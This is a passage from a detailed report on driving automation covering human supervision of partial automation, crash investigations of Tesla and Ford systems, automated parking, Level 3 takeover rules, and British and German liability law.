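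The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people with whatever they could not automate, including catching the machine's failures. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice and a mental picture of the situation that takes time to build. She cited evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when little changes. As automation improves, its failures become rarer, so the person gets less practice at handling them.

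Complacency adds to the difficulty. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people to do two tasks in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. People caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the gauges missed few failures, which suggests that complacency comes less from laziness than from moving attention to where it seems more useful. A driver who looks at a phone while the car steers well is doing something similar. Studies that the NTSB reviewed found that drivers look away for longer and do more unrelated things when they use partial automation than when they drive manually. They do even more unrelated things with newer systems that steer for longer without interruption.

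A driver who is watching the road may still fail to prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track until it failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane. Twenty-one of them saw the obstacle but crashed because they expected the car to steer around it.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, found that as machines took on more of a task, people performed better in routine operation and had somewhat less work to do. But they understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. These problems seemed most likely to increase between the second and third of the four stages described earlier, when the machine moves from analysing information to choosing an action. Lane centring crosses that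 boundary, but a lane-departure warning does not. In an attack, the same boundary lies between software that marks vehicles in an image and software that recommends which one to strike.

Most of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the pattern with licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Training and teamwork may protect people from some of the harm. Most drivers supervise the automation alone and without instruction, so the laboratory findings probably apply better to them than to a trained military crew.

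### Watching the driver

Manufacturers first tried to check whether drivers were paying attention by measuring small forces on the steering wheel. This can show only that a hand is on the wheel, and drivers easily fail to keep one there. In the 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, the first fatal crash involving partial automation that the NTSB investigated, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

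A camera gives more direct evidence of attention, but two fatal crashes in 2024 showed its limits. Both involved Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using hands-free BlueCruise at night. In San Antonio, Texas, one of the cars was travelling at about 75 mph when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. BlueCruise issued an alert only after the driver had looked away continuously for at least five seconds, and even a brief glance at the road restarted the count. In the last five seconds before the crash, as the car covered about 167 metres, the Ford driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Between these glances he looked at the central screen. The system classed him as attentive, although he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

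In Philadelphia eight days later, a driver who had been drinking hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and killed both of their drivers. The camera recorded her as looking ahead. NTSB investigators sat in an identical car and held a phone at the top of the steering wheel, as she had probably done. The camera faces the driver and does not capture objects between the wheel and the windscreen, so the system recorded a person staring at the phone as watching the road.

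Neither car braked automatically. According to the NTSB, Ford's emergency braking probably couldn't handle either situation because of the speed, the darkness and the stationary vehicles. The driver was supposed to cover the system's weaknesses, with the camera there to keep the driver attentive, but all of these safeguards failed at once.

Stricter monitoring already exists. To earn top marks from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, a car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds, or for a total of 10 seconds within 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. A car meeting that standard should have warned the San Antonio driver about his accumulated glances. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* sets out American criteria that allow more time. A car must give two kinds of alert within 10 seconds,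 and either a third kind or an emergency slowdown before 20. A Lexus system acted sooner than these criteria require, alerting the driver after four seconds and starting to slow the car after 16. But the drivers in the test-track experiment crashed even though they had their eyes on the obstacle, so better cameras would not solve the whole problem.

### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

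The main American evidence comes from IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance claims. HLDI found that forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking reduced claims for damage to other vehicles by 8% in Nissan Rogues and 13% in BMWs and Minis (IIHS, 2024). Adding lane centring to adaptive cruise control brought no further significant reduction in either case. But claims data include many low-speed collisions that lane centring cannot prevent, and these could hide a benefit on fast roads.

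Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore examined police reports from 17 states, counting only the types of crash that partial automation might prevent. At first the Nissan system looked effective. Rogues with warning and emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. The reduction was 54% for those that also had adaptive cruise control, and 62% for those with the partial automation system. Lane-departure crashes were 44% less frequent in Rogues with both partial automation and lane departure prevention.

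Cicchino found that the advantage was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system and lane centring often does not work. It was largest in the dark. Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights, which probably explained at least part of the difference. Among the BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on lane-departure crashes.

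These results do not prove that partial automation has no benefit. The data did not show whether drivers had switched the systems on, and the cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. But crash avoidance features show clear benefits despite similar gaps in the data. HLDI (2025) found that Mazdas with more complete sets of these features generally had larger reductions in claims. Unlike lane centring, these features act only when there is danger, so they give the driver little reason to stop paying attention.

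Tesla makes much stronger claims, repeatedly telling investors and customers that Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system despite its name, is far safer than a human driver. A letter to NHTSA from the Office of Senator Markey (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, called the analysis behind this claim "weak and misleading". A fair comparison has to match the cars, roads and drivers. Otherwise, a hidden difference, such as the Rogue's headlights, can look like a benefit of automation. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in an IIHS study (2026), but this result does not support Tesla's claim because Waymo's cars do not depend on a person's supervision.

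Federal crash reports cannot settle the matter either. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla learns of most of its crashes through data its cars transmit. Ford's system was not set up to detect reportable crashes, and the company learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably misses many crashes, so the figures are weak evidence of which company's system is safer.

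NHTSA is also investigating both companies for possible defects. In October 2024 it began to examine whether Full Self-Driving copes with poor visibility, and in March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering nine crashes, one of them fatal. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and is a step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The agency found that the system did not adequately warn drivers when glare or fog blinded its cameras. Without a warning, drivers must notice the failure themselves before they can compensate for it. CBT News lists a separate investigation into reports that Teslas using the system ran red lights.

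David Shepardson of Reuters reported in spring 2026 that NHTSA had three investigations into BlueCruise pending when the NTSB published its findings. A Ford spokesperson said the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to ArcaMax. That does not answer the NTSB's main criticism, which was of the design. Ford chose to let a brief glance restart the alert timer, and to let drivers turn off emergency braking while using BlueCruise and set a cruising speed 20 mph over the limit.

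### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Both had been standing beside the SUV. According to Tesla, McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed while it continued to steer.

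McGee settled with the plaintiffs, and the case against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami. Tesla argued that the car was not defective and that McGee alone was to blame. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let Autopilot operate on a road it was not designed for, had failed to keep drivers attentive, and had encouraged them to expect too much of the system. McGee admitted fault but testified that he had trusted the car to brake for an obstacle.

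In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, CBT News reported. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing its total to about $243 million. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026).

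Some countries have laws that hold the manufacturer responsible while a more highly automated car drives itself, but Autopilot was a Level 2 system and McGee was clearly the driver. Although he had a duty to watch the road, the jury held Tesla partly responsible. The company had decided where the system would work and how it would check his attention. The case also resembles the responsibility gap described earlier, since Tesla knew the system's limits but assigned responsibility to McGee, who accepted it and misjudged those limits.

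Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that the verdict wrongly creates a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the court agrees, manufacturers will have less reason to add better driver monitoring before their competitors do.

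Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues more narrowly that punitive damages have no legal basis when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But a manufacturer can behave badly enough to deserve punishment even when the driver caused most of the crash, so the jury's division of responsibility does not by itself settle whether punitive damages are justified. The court could cancel the punitive damages, which make up more than four fifths of the award, and still leave Tesla a third responsible for the crash.

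## Automated parking

A hands-free car still needs a driver who watches the road, but at least one parking system works without a driver. Manufacturers automated parking in five steps, each of which moved the person further from the controls.

### From the steering wheel to an empty car

The earliest automated parking systems only steered. Toyota offered one on the Prius in Japan in 2003. In a typical version, ultrasonic sensors in the bumpers measure the gap between parked cars as the driver passes. Software plans a path into the space and a motor turns the steering wheel, while the driver uses the pedals to control how fast the car moves and when it stops.

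Later systems also accelerate and brake, with the driver still in the seat. UN Regulation 79 allows automated steering for parking at up to 10 km/h. If the system also accelerates and brakes, the car must be able to detect obstacles in its path and stop for them.

In remote parking, the driver gets out and holds down a button on a key or phone while the car moves into the space. Regulation 79 requires the remote control to be within 6 metres of the car. The car must stop immediately if the driver lets go, walks out of range or loses the signal. SAE International treats this as partial automation (Level 2) and calls the person outside a remote driver. The remote driver's job is to watch the car's path and release the button if, for example, a dog runs in front of the car.

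Summon features can move a car over longer distances. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, describes two versions. "Dumb Summon" moves a car straight into or out of a space. "Actually Smart Summon" drives it to the location of the user's phone or another chosen place, steering around objects or stopping for them. The user can watch through the car's cameras in the app.

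In driverless valet parking, the driver leaves the car at a drop-off point in a garage equipped for it and walks away. The garage guides the car to a space and later brings it back.

| Step | Who watches | Who can stop the car | Who normally answers for a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | Driver | Driver, with the brake | Driver |
| Steering and pedals, driver seated | Driver, helped by the car's sensors | Driver or car | Driver |
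| Remote parking | Driver standing nearby, helped by the car's sensors | Driver, by releasing the button, or car | Driver |
| Summon | User, by eye or through the app, helped by the car's cameras | User, by releasing the button, or car | User |
| Driverless valet parking (Germany) | Sensors in the garage | Garage system, or a technical supervisor at a distance | The car's keeper, through compulsory insurance |

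A manufacturer may share liability at any step if its product is defective, as Tesla did in the *Benavides* case.

German law treats driverless cars differently because nobody is driving. The keeper, usually the owner, is liable for damage the car causes in operation even if the keeper did nothing wrong, so an owner may be liable for a collision that happens while they are on a plane. The insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the fault, such as the maker of the car or of the garage equipment. This provides compensation for the victim, but it doesn't mean the owner had any control over the car. The law also requires a technical supervisor who can deactivate the car remotely.

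### Why parking came before the motorway

Driverless parking became possible early partly because designers could shrink the operating domain. A system for one garage has to handle only a fixed set of ramps, pillars and lanes, under a roof and in lighting that the operator controls, whereas a motorway system has to handle roadworks, stopped vehicles and anything else that turns up over thousands of kilometres of road. The garage system's designers can test every route a car will take and alter the building where the software has trouble. In a narrower domain, the machine needs fewer abilities before people can safely leave it alone. Some proposed rules for autonomous weapons rely on similar limits, restricting where and for how long the weapons can be used.

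Low speed helps in several ways. Kinetic energy is half the mass multiplied by the square of the speed, so a car moving at a tenth of the speed has a hundredth of the energy. For a car weighing 1,800 kilograms:

- At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s): ½ × 1,800 × 13.9² ≈ 174,000 joules
- At 5 km/h (1.39 m/s): ½ × 1,800 × 1.39² ≈ 1,740 joules

A car moving at 50 km/h has as much kinetic energy as it would gain by falling about 10 metres, compared with 10 centimetres at 5 km/h. With the hard braking assumed earlier, the car can stop in 12 centimetres at 5 km/h, a hundredth of the distance it needs at 50 km/h. A parking system therefore needs a sensor range of only a few metres. At 130 km/h the same braking takes about 80 metres, so a motorway system has to recognise obstacles from much further away.

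A parking system can also nearly always stop safely. If the software can't interpret a situation or a sensor fails, the car can stand still until someone fixes the problem, and the worst result is usually a blocked lane in the garage. On a motorway, stopping can be deadly, as it was for the Honda driver in San Antonio, so a motorway system that reaches its limits needs either a person ready to take over or some way of getting the car off the road.

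This also eases the trade-off between missed and false braking. In a garage, a needless stop delays the car by a few seconds, and a driver following at 5 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react can stop in just over 2 metres. Designers can therefore set the threshold for braking very low, though not so low that the car becomes useless because it stops for every shadow.

A car at walking pace has little energy, but it can still crush a small child under a wheel or pin someone against a wall. When the US government made reversing cameras compulsory in 2014, it estimated that light vehicles killed about 210 people a year by backing into or over them. Human drivers were controlling these vehicles, and most were moving slowly.

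Even so, the comparison shows that how much a person delegates does not determine how dangerous the delegation is. Driverless valet parking is at Level 4, but a wrong decision by the system will usually do no more than dent a door. Emergency braking leaves a car at Level 0, yet a wrong decision at 100 km/h could kill several people. Partial automation on a motorway also delegates less than valet parking and puts more lives at risk. The automation level does not indicate what the machine could do if it went wrong or how easily it could stop, and someone deciding whether to allow a delegation needs to know both.

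### Driverless valet parking in Stuttgart

The leading example of a tightly bounded domain is an automated parking system developed by Bosch and Mercedes-Benz. Bosch reported that in 2019, after an assessment by the testing company TÜV Rheinland, the companies obtained a special permit to run it without human supervision in the Mercedes-Benz Museum garage in Stuttgart. On 30 November 2022, they announced that Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) had approved it for commercial use with privately owned cars. Reuters' *Bosch, Mercedes-Benz to roll out fully-automated parking at Stuttgart Airport* (2022) noted that the approval covered only one garage, P6 at Stuttgart Airport.

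According to Bosch, the driver books a space in advance, leaves the car in a set drop-off area and starts the manoeuvre in an app once everyone has got out. The system checks that the route to the space is clear and that the other technical requirements are met. The app then notifies the driver that the garage has taken control. Sensors in the building monitor the lane and its surroundings and send information to the car, which converts it into steering, acceleration and braking. The car can drive up and down ramps between floors. If the sensors detect an obstacle, the car stops until the way is clear.

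The building's sensors therefore do most of the monitoring. They can cover corners that a car's own cameras could not see around, and because they don't move, engineers can check in advance what they will miss. The handover is also unusually clear, because the driver receives a message at a known moment, before the car has moved, and never has to respond to a request for help after they have stopped paying attention.

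German law ties the approval of driverless vehicles to where they operate. The bill behind the 2021 law on autonomous driving, published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, allowed driverless vehicles on public roads only where the authorities had approved both the vehicle and its operating area. A car approved to park itself in P6 would need separate approval to do so in the garage next door. The operating domain is therefore a legal limit on the delegation of control to the car, whereas a manufacturer's advice about where to use a feature works only if the customer follows it.

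The limit also makes expansion slow, because each new garage needs equipment and approval. The service began with certain S-Class and EQS cars built since July 2022, and Mercedes-Benz later extended it to seven models. In January 2023, Bosch and the garage operator APCOA planned to equip 15 more German garages (Brook-Jones, 2023, *Bosch and APCOA to expand automated valet parking service in Germany*). Bosch had spoken of equipping several hundred garages worldwide within a few years.

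By late 2026 there was little public sign of that expansion, and it is unclear whether the Stuttgart service is still running. In November 2026, Stuttgart Airport's *Parking* page listed P6 as open for short-term parking without mentioning the driverless service. Bosch's *Parking* page of current products does not mention it either, although the company had a separate page for it in 2024. *Flughafen Stuttgart vergibt Parkbetrieb an landeseigene PBW*, on the aviation news site airliners.de, reports that PBW, a state-owned company, will take over the airport's roughly 11,000 spaces from APCOA in 2027. None of this proves that the service was unsafe. Equipping a whole building for a few expensive models may simply be poor business.

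### Tesla's Summon in an open car park

Tesla's Summon needs no equipment in the car park, so it can work in far more places than systems that do. A person remains responsible for the car, since Tesla classes Summon as a Level 2 system. Regulation 79 and its 6-metre limit do not apply in the United States, where users can summon a car from much further away.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 6 January 2025, covering about 2.6 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025) lists 16 reported crashes, 12 of them involving an older version called Smart Summon. In all four crashes with the newer version, the car failed to detect a post or a parked vehicle. Some users said they had released the button, or seen the danger, too late to prevent the crash. Tesla had reported none of these crashes under the federal reporting order. The order applies to publicly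 accessible roads, so collisions on private property may never reach the national database.

The agency closed the case on 3 April 2026. By then it had counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, most of which it learned about from Tesla. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) reports that nobody was injured, no car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, and no crash set off an airbag or left a car needing a tow. The cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards.

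Most incidents happened near the start of a session, often as the car reversed close to an obstacle or kerb. The app did not give those users a complete view around the car. Even with a perfect view, they would have had little chance of stopping it in time. At 5 km/h, a car travels 2.1 metres during a 1.5-second reaction, and a half-second delay between phone and car would add another 0.7 metres. The car would reach a bollard one metre behind its bumper in only 0.7 seconds. Software can easily stop a car in time at low speed, but a person outside the car often cannot because the obstacles in a car park are so close.

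In two other crashes, snow partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras. The software did not detect the obstruction, and each car drove into an empty parked vehicle. Both users could see the blocked camera view in the app but did not stop the car. In another case, a car did not stop for a gate arm across a garage exit, and the user did not intervene.

These crashes show the main weakness of stopping as a fallback: something has to trigger it. Because the user must hold down a button, the car stops if they drop the phone or lose the connection. But if they keep pressing because they trust the car, the software has to detect either the obstacle or its own inability to see, and in the snow it detected neither. A weapon would have the same problem even if stopping were as safe for it as for a parked car.

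Tesla sent out six software updates during the investigation. Four, all in January 2025, improved the detection of blocked cameras. One in February improved the response to moving gates, and one in November added a separate neural network for detecting objects. NHTSA closed the case without ordering a recall because incidents were rare and minor. It said that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect, and that it could act again.

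The agency described the incidents as a fraction of 1% of "millions" of sessions, but did not compare this with how often people hit things when they park. Sessions are short, so a low rate per session can still be a high rate per kilometre. If there had been two million sessions averaging 50 metres, 97 crashes would mean about one every 1,000 kilometres. The true rate could be much lower if there were more sessions, or higher if users did not report small scrapes.

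None of the 97 crashes caused an injury, which is reassuring. But even if they are a fair sample, the true share of such crashes that injure someone could be as high as about 3%, by the statistical rule of three. A short bollard is also roughly the height of a small child. The software may be much better at recognising children than bollards, since designers usually train such software specifically to detect people, but the crash counts cannot confirm this.

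The Stuttgart system and Tesla's Summon both move cars at low speed and can stop them, and the low speed probably explains why Summon's errors caused only minor damage. But nobody has prepared the places where Summon is used. Tesla intends it for "parking lots and private property", which can include snow, unfamiliar gates and children walking between cars. The Stuttgart system must find the route clear before it accepts the car, whereas in an open car park the user must do most of that checking, perhaps from across the car park with a partial view on a phone.

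## Cars that hand the driving back, and whom the law calls the driver

The user is responsible for the car throughout a Tesla Summon session. Under conditional automation (Level 3), the driver has no driving duties until the car issues a takeover request. This arrangement depends on a handover lasting a few seconds, and lawmakers have had to decide who is responsible for what happens during it.

### Ten seconds to take over

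The main technical rule is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. The original version capped their speed at 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place.

The driver must switch the system on deliberately, while sitting in the driver's seat, belted and available to take over. The car's self-check must show no fault, its data recorder must be working, and the weather and road must suit the system. Pedestrians and cyclists must be banned from the road, and traffic in opposite directions must be physically separated. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the car must normally issue a takeover request at once.

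The car checks whether the driver is available from signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. At least two signs must have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, the car gives a warning, and if the driver does not react suitably within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. This regulation therefore allows a driver to watch a film on the car's own screen, but not to sleep.

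A takeover request consists of a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. Any film playing on the car's screen stops immediately. Within four seconds the request must become more insistent and include a vibration. The car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the request before it begins an automatic stop. It then brakes with its hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It should stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane.

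At the maximum speed, this takes a long stretch of road:

- Ten seconds at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s): 361 metres
- Braking to a standstill at 4 m/s²: 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres

If the car does not slow down during the request, it travels more than half a kilometre in about 19 seconds before it stops. For an event known in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to complete this sequence before reaching it. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or a load that has fallen off a lorry, the car need only issue the request when it detects the hazard, which may leave the driver less than ten seconds before reaching it. The system itself must therefore be able to stop for a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates.

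After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, the car may begin its stop immediately instead of waiting the ten-second minimum. If a collision is imminent, which the regulation defines as one that could not be avoided by braking at less than 5 m/s², the car must brake as hard as necessary or swerve without waiting for the driver. It may delay switching off until the danger has passed, and it may weaken or suppress any steering or pedal input that would itself cause a collision. The rules for cars therefore already include the machine veto that Smith thought people might overlook. By contrast, UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in ordinary cars, requires that the driver be able to interrupt the braking.

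### Hands on the wheel and understanding of the road

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly people resume driving. The studies' mean times averaged about 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 98 metres. People were faster when the situation was urgent, when the request included a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect. A separate review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, linked takeover alerts to 65% shorter times and head-up displays to 15% shorter times.

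The average takeover time of 2.7 seconds doesn't show whether ten seconds is enough for the slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020) cautioned in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the 129-study analysis used mean times, and that collisions happen among the outliers. The effect of urgency also suggests that the short times partly reflect the short deadlines experimenters set. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) let 26 people in a motorway simulator take over at their own pace, the times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

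Under Regulation 157, a driver who is slow to take over has some protection because the car will stop by itself, though stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous. A driver who takes over quickly may be at greater risk, because takeover time measures only how soon someone starts to operate the controls. Martens and Zhang noted that the analysis did not examine how well people drove afterwards.

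Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter directly tested how well people understand a traffic scene in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017). They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, lasting from 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a view from above and judged the cars' relative speeds. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and were still getting better at judging speed at 20 seconds.

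These times are only a rough guide, because participants watched clips instead of driving, which is easier in some ways than taking over a real car. But they suggest a driver can be steering for several seconds before knowing what is around the car. The average driver has taken over by 2.7 seconds, and a car at 130 km/h travels about 155 metres between then and 7 seconds.

The regulation deals with part of this problem. A driver who takes hold of the wheel after a request gets control only if the car also confirms that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or mirrors, though a camera can't confirm what they have understood. A driver can also take over by steering, braking or accelerating firmly enough while holding the wheel. After the handover, the car may not switch automatically to continuous steering assistance, which reduces the risk that the driver wrongly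 thinks the car is still steering.

### The market for conditional automation

Few people have been able to use such a system, and in 2026 the main European manufacturers withdrew theirs. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in 2022, and BMW followed with Personal Pilot in March 2024. Personal Pilot cost €6,000 and worked only at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated carriageways, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. Drive Pilot eventually reached 95 km/h in Germany, a speed at which a car covers 264 metres in ten seconds.

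BMW decided to leave its Level 3 system out of the updated 7 Series in April 2026, after Mercedes-Benz had done much the same with the S-Class (electrive, *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*, 2026). BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said there was too little demand to make the technology profitable. S&P Global (2026) adds that the systems frequently switched themselves off, which disappointed customers, and that Stellantis had shelved its programme in 2025. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that demand only partly explains BMW's decision, because the company had "managed rather than solved" the handover problem.

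Drive Pilot, the only system of its kind for private cars in the United States, went on sale there in late 2023. Mercedes-Benz paused it in January 2026, as Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. The company told WardsAuto that it was still developing a conditional system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h). The first such car on the market anywhere was Honda's Legend saloon in Japan. Honda leased only 100 Legends with the system from 2021 and later stopped making the model.

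China has moved in the other direction. In December 2025 its industry ministry issued its first Level 3 permits, for one model from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand. The permits allowed designated companies to run the cars on set roads, at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and 80 km/h in Beijing, but did not open sales to the public. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that the ministry was preparing mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4, with requirements to train and inform users. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), on the state portal China.org.cn, reported in June that the draft was complete and awaiting approval.

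BMW and Mercedes-Benz are now concentrating on more capable partial automation. These systems may work on more roads and at higher speeds than Personal Pilot did, but the driver must watch the road throughout. Customers may therefore have more responsibility even though the car does more of the driving.

### The British answer: a user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a sharp legal boundary for a technology that improves gradually. A vehicle is self-driving if it is designed to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it so that they can intervene immediately. A car that needs a watchful driver therefore does not qualify, even if the driver rarely has to act.

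The transport secretary decides whether a vehicle passes. The authorisation must identify the self-driving feature, where and in what circumstances it may operate, and how people switch it on and off. If a car has several such features, it must be possible to tell which one was on at any moment. The authorisation takes effect when the government enters it in a public register. The legal position of the person in the driver's seat changes on that date, though engineers may already have improved the software through dozens of updates.

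The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of *user-in-charge*, someone in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so while the authorised feature is on. The user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, such as speeding or careless driving. The immunity does not cover the user's own condition or qualifications, so someone who is drunk or has no licence can still commit an offence. It also excludes unpaid tolls, certain parking offences and cases where the user has tampered with the car so that the feature works where it should not.

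Each authorised car must also have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually expected to be the manufacturer or software developer. This company must be of good repute, have sound finances, and take general responsibility for ensuring the car continues to pass the self-driving test. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the government can suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. The Act also allows fines on the company and makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false safety information.

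The government has yet to put most of this into practice. It plans to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*. It cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and its consultation on the draft ran until September 2026. Permits for driverless passenger services have been available since May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to market a car to British users unless the government has listed or authorised it as self-driving. They may still use "autonomous emergency braking", because the phrase describes one function rather than the whole car.

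### Germany and the new UN rules

Under Germany's 2017 amendments to its Road Traffic Act, a person who activates a conditional system and uses it to control the car is still the driver. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must remain alert enough to respond. The driver must take over without delay when the system signals them to, or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer work as intended.

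In civil claims, German law presumes the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. The keeper of the car is liable regardless of fault, as with driverless parking. The car must record the time and place of each change of control and each takeover request, which can help a driver show that the system was driving.

The newest international rules, which a UN vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026, cover automated driving more broadly, including cars that never need a person to take over. They require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have their safety procedures audited, record data and monitor their cars after sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on these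 procedures and on a *safety case*, a manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe.

The rules consist of two instruments, and neither applied automatically on adoption. UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month. But the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) for one of them, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, started a six-month objection period on 28 July. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object, so the outcome will not be known before late January 2027. The other instrument is a global technical regulation. Each country must incorporate it into its own law or explain why it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

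In comments to NHTSA on the draft, Consumer Reports (2026) argued that regulators should judge a system that is driving as a driver, because it has taken on that role. It also warned that comparison with an imaginary careful driver means little without objective criteria, and that a safety case could become a paperwork exercise if nobody independent checks it. This criticism matters for handovers because Regulation 157 sets times and braking limits that a tester can measure, whereas a broad requirement to hand over safely depends more on the manufacturer's argument and the authority's ability to challenge it.

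### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish applied the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her examples was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the crew to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Elish argued that accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes and paid too little attention to how automation had affected their skills and understanding. The Tempe prosecution also partly fits the pattern, though Vasquez was watching television instead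 of monitoring the road, as her job required.

A conditional system could put ordinary drivers in a similar position, because it hands the driving back to them just when it reaches its limits. The table shows their responsibility for the driving at each stage under the British and German laws.

| Stage | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Before a takeover request | Immune from driving offences | Must take over if obvious circumstances require it |
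| During the request, before taking over | Still immune | Must take over without delay |
| Period has ended without a response | Immunity ends, unless the car fails to deal safely with the lack of response | In breach of the duty to take over |
| After taking over | Responsible as a driver, with limited protection for the car's earlier actions | Responsible as a driver |

Both laws protect a driver who is reading when the car suddenly makes a mistake, but the British protection is clearer. The German duty to notice obvious problems makes it easier for a court to blame the driver, since a danger can seem much more obvious after a crash than it did to someone lawfully looking at a screen.

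Both laws may, however, hold a driver responsible for falling asleep and missing the request. This need not create a moral crumple zone, because the driver knew about the duty to stay available and could have kept to it. Under the tracing condition described earlier, responsibility can be traced to the choice to use the system while too tired. Britain also requires a long enough transition period, a request that people with disabilities can perceive, and a car that deals safely with a driver who does not respond.

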